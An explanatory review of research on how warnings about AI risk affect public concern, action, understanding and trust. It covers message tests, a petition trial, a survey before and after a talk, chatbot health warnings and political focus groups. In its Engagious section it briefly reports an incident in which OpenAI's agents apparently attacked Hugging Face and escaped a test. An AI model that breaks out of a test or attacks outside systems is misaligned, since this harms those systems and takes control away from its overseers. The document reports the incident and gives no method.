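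Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead to action. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. For each question, the person picked the message most likely to make them do something such as sign a petition, and the one least likely to.

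In its simplest form, the score for this kind of test is:

score = share of appearances in which people pick the message as best − share in which they pick it as worst

If a message appears 100 times and people call it the best 20 times and the worst 35 times, it scores −15 points. Each of the 18 messages would have appeared about 3,500 times, which is enough to rank them fairly precisely.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children did about equally well. Existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups.

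A theme's average can depend heavily on the wording of three sentences. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, whose speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages averaged about zero, meaning that people picked them as best and worst almost equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher, though probably not high enough to overtake jobs.

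The more serious weakness is that people have to pick a best and a worst message, even if all four would get them to act or none would. The scores therefore can't show how many people any message would mobilise. People may also be poor judges of what would move them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme people chose most often may therefore lead many of them to take a training course and ignore the petition.

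Two of the four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, one for the Centre for Future Generations and one for Blue State. They have a practical reason to want an accurate answer, since a campaign with the wrong message wastes money. But they had argued for talking about everyday harms, and they chose the messages that represented each side of the argument. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether their explanation, that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, applies to AI.

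### A trial with a real petition

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reported a preregistered trial that came closer to measuring action. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. It also gave them a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed.

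The lab combined its measures of willingness into an index from 0 to 100. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index ranks the harms against one another. It doesn't measure the share of readers who took action, so the scores don't show that environmental damage mobilised seven times as many people as extinction.

In an invented example, 30% of people sign after reading about the environment and 24% after reading about extinction, with the other harms in between. An index that compares the harms only with each other could spread those 6 percentage points across most of its scale. The extinction message would then look ineffective, although it persuaded nearly as many people as the environment message.

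Signing the petition is better evidence of action than a stated intention, because people put their names to it. But signing takes less than a minute, and participants had just spent time reading about AI, which few people do outside a study. The total also doesn't show how many would have signed without reading anything, and that number could be large because most Britons already want more regulation.

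The size of the groups limits how precisely the harms can be compared. The lab planned eight conditions in its proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. If it kept to that number, each group had about 430 people. With around 25% signing, two groups would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The trial could therefore detect a large difference in signatures between extinction and the environment, but might easily miss a small one between jobs and relationships.

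Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also readier to act against current harms and harms to others they feel responsible for. This fits the low score for extinction, since a warning about the distant future leaves people with nobody in particular to be angry with. But the lab didn't randomly assign people to be made angry. People who are already active in politics may both get angry more easily and sign more petitions. If so, making a message angrier would achieve little.

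The news may also have influenced the results. During the trial, there was a scandal about people using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make fake nude images. In the week the scandal was most prominent, participants wrote much more often that they were angry about the safety of children. If the lab had run the trial in a month with a different scandal, the ranking might have been different.

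The lab wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately. An article published by Waging Nonviolence (2025), which the lab lists among its own work, had already argued that movements need compelling stories to unite people's grievances, and speakers who can describe AI's threats in human terms. The finding about anger agrees with what the lab already thought. Its donors also include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder used to work closely with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, so some readers may distrust the finding that environmental damage came top. Registering the plan in advance makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards, but researchers could still write a stronger text about the harm they know best.

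A separate experiment gives some support to the environmental result. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, tested messages about AI and energy use. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies, and it made little difference whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist.

Extinction came last in both the British trial and the American message test, although the two used different methods. The other rankings were less consistent, with jobs first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British trial. The American test had no messages about the environment, so this difference could be due to the choice of topics as much as to the country.

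People can also respond to warnings privately, by using AI less. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a poll from September 2026 in which almost one in four Britons said that recent warnings had made them cut down on AI or, less often, stop using it. This suggests that extinction warnings can change behaviour, but the poll relied on people's own explanations of why they had changed. People in the King's College London survey had most often cited privacy and security, so some people in this poll may have mentioned the warnings only because the question did.

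### A book talk at Harvard

Message tests usually give people a few sentences to read. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied what happens when people listen to the argument for an hour. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13.

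About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

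Most people didn't change their estimates. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. People who had known little about the subject changed most.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
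| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These averages are less exact than they look because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

The audience was also highly unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher gave 5% in 2023 in answer to a similar question that didn't include the instruction about unimpeded companies. People who choose to attend a talk about why AI may kill everyone are probably more open to the argument than those who don't. A further 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the remaining answers would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

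The two surveys had no comparison group of people who didn't hear the talk. The event probably caused most of the change, because nothing else was likely to alter so many people's views within about an hour. But a comparison group at a different kind of talk could have shown how much of the change came from Soares's arguments, and how much from being in a room with a speaker who plainly hoped for a higher number. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a better design. Everyone answers questions before and after reading, but different people read different packets of articles. One packet emphasises severe, large-scale dangers, to check that a single reading session can change views enough for the researchers to notice.

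Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin asked the questions and was the study's other co-author. Both had an interest in finding that the evening had worked. They disclose these roles and list most of the study's weaknesses themselves, which makes it easier to judge, but independent researchers would have made it more convincing.

### Why a higher estimate doesn't prove understanding

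Kestin and Soares suggest that people's growing confidence is a sign that they had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. It could be, but a bad argument from a fluent speaker may also leave someone with a new opinion and more confidence in it.

In the screening trials, researchers could check people's estimates against a known answer. Nobody knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so researchers can't tell whether a person who raises their estimate from 50% to 70% has moved closer to the truth. Even if the probability were known, a person could give the right number by copying the speaker, without being able to explain why it was right.

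The differences between newcomers and experts don't settle the matter either. Before the talk, people gave similar estimates however familiar they were with the arguments. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more. A sceptic could say that the newcomers had heard one side put forcefully and got carried away. Soares could reply that the experts had already taken his arguments into account, so only the newcomers had anything to learn. The survey had no questions about the arguments, so neither could prove their explanation.

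A test of understanding would ask people to explain why a developer might lose control of a system that had seemed obedient in tests, and to give the best reason to think this won't happen. One counterargument Kestin raised was that chatbots may grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. A listener who could describe that argument and Soares's answer to it would have learned something, even if her estimate stayed at 50%. She might sensibly become less confident after finding out how much experts disagree.

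### Warnings about chatbots and health

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied a danger that people can do more about, bad medical information from chatbots. The researchers, who work at American universities, preregistered an experiment with 500 American adults.

The comparison group saw only the kind of disclaimer that chatbot companies put at the bottom of the screen, "AI can make mistakes". The other participants read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it, and gave an example of an unsuitable answer to a health question. Some cards covered risks of chatbots in general and others covered risks specific to health. Half of the groups that saw cards also read about how chatbots work, for example that they generate text from probabilities and that it can be hard to trace where an answer came from. Everyone then saw the same five chatbot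 conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

| Outcome, out of 5 | Standard disclaimer | Risk cards | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 | −0.45 | −0.66 to −0.24 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 | −0.14 | −0.35 to 0.07 |

The cards clearly lowered trust, and the health cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how chatbots work may have lowered it slightly further, but that difference could be due to chance. None of the cards made people more confident about when to use a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted they would.

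People with the cards became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with a disability or illness. They still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship. This may be because someone who feels lonely wants a reply, and a web search returns only a list of pages.

Lower trust is a success only if people had trusted chatbots too much. They may well have, but the experiment didn't test whether the cards helped them tell good answers from bad ones. A reader who learned to distrust every chatbot answer would lower average trust just as much as one who learned to check a chatbot's advice on medicines, but only the second would have learned to place her trust well by O'Neill's standard.

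Confidence has a similar problem. People in both groups were already fairly sure that they could decide when to rely on a chatbot, perhaps too sure, so a small drop might have been an improvement. The cards raised confidence among people who did well on a test of AI knowledge and lowered it among people who disliked thinking hard about problems. These findings came from 15 exploratory comparisons, and the knowledge test had only two questions, so the findings need repeating before a company designs its warnings around them.

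This experiment measured trust in the product that the cards warned about. The third aim is to earn trust in the communicator, and the researchers didn't ask whether participants trusted whoever had written the cards. A frank warning could lower trust in a chatbot but raise trust in the company that published the warning, much as frankness about vaccines raised trust in health authorities in the experiments by Petersen and colleagues.

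### Expert opinion and a real incident

A communicator can tell people how many experts believe a danger is real instead of explaining the danger itself, as van der Linden and colleagues did with climate change. Such a message is harder to write honestly about extinction from AI, because AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely. A communicator could truthfully say that many researchers take the risk seriously, but would mislead people by implying that most of them expect extinction.

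Trippenbach and colleagues included appeals to consensus in their message test. For jobs and children, people said that messages describing a risk would motivate them more than messages about how many people agreed. The test doesn't show whether people would have learned more about expert opinion from one kind of message than from the other.

Citing experts also had mixed results in focus groups run by Engagious, an American research company. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence. The July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

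In August the company replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", because a danger that people had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed real.

Nobody can say how much the Hugging Face incident contributed, because no group heard the August script without it. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, as could the news that people had seen in the intervening weeks. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or give any scores. Even so, a true story about agents escaping from a test may well be more convincing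 than a billionaire's opinion.

This is campaign research, which looks for a persuasive script. The company wanted a case for safety rules that would appeal to both conservatives and liberals, and it says it found one. It also tested an optimistic script from the other side and judged its arguments weak, but it doesn't report who wrote that script or how hard they tried.

The most useful result may come from the July round, when participants supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants those rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. People on both sides liked some of the same proposals, but each group met separately, so the tests don't show that they could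 have agreed on a law together.

The Hugging Face story seems to persuade people, and it might also inform them, since it gives them a fact they didn't know. But it would inform them only if they understood what the fact was evidence for. The attack showed that AI agents can break out of a test and do real damage, but it didn't show that such agents could kill everyone.

### Comparing the results

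The table shows what the main studies found about concern, action, understanding and trust. A dash means the study's main results don't cover that outcome.

| Study | Concern | Action | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | — | — | — |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | — | People chose jobs and children as most motivating, extinction as least | — | — |
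| Social Change Lab | — | Environment first and extinction last; over a quarter signed a petition | — | — |
| Kestin and Soares | Higher estimates of the risk after a talk | — | — | — |
| Zhou and colleagues | — | — | Confidence in deciding when to use chatbots didn't change | Lower trust in chatbots |
| Engagious | A real incident seemed to make catastrophe more plausible | Support for rules, with or without fear of catastrophe | — | — |

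Extinction messages can therefore raise concern about extinction and still do badly at getting people to act. Witte's model would predict this if people see no convincing remedy. However, none of these studies tested the same extinction message with and without a believable remedy, so the cause might instead be that the danger seems far off or that there is nobody to blame.

The column for understanding has only one entry, which is about how confident people felt. None of these results shows whether a message taught people how AI could cause serious harm, why experts disagree about it or what the proposed rules would do. Nor do they show whether people trusted a campaigner, scientist or company more or less after hearing a warning, or whether that trust would survive if the warning proved exaggerated. The studies mostly measured people's reactions straight away, and none brought opponents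 together to see whether a message made a dispute easier to settle.

To find out how the aims affect one another, researchers would have to measure several of them in the same people. They could randomly assign participants to read about extinction, jobs or neither, with a fair account of the uncertainty in each text. Everyone would then answer questions about the arguments, rate the sender's honesty and be invited to sign a real petition. The researchers would question them again some months later. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30% in the share who sign, they would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 3,750 in total, which is only slightly more than Social Change Lab recruited.
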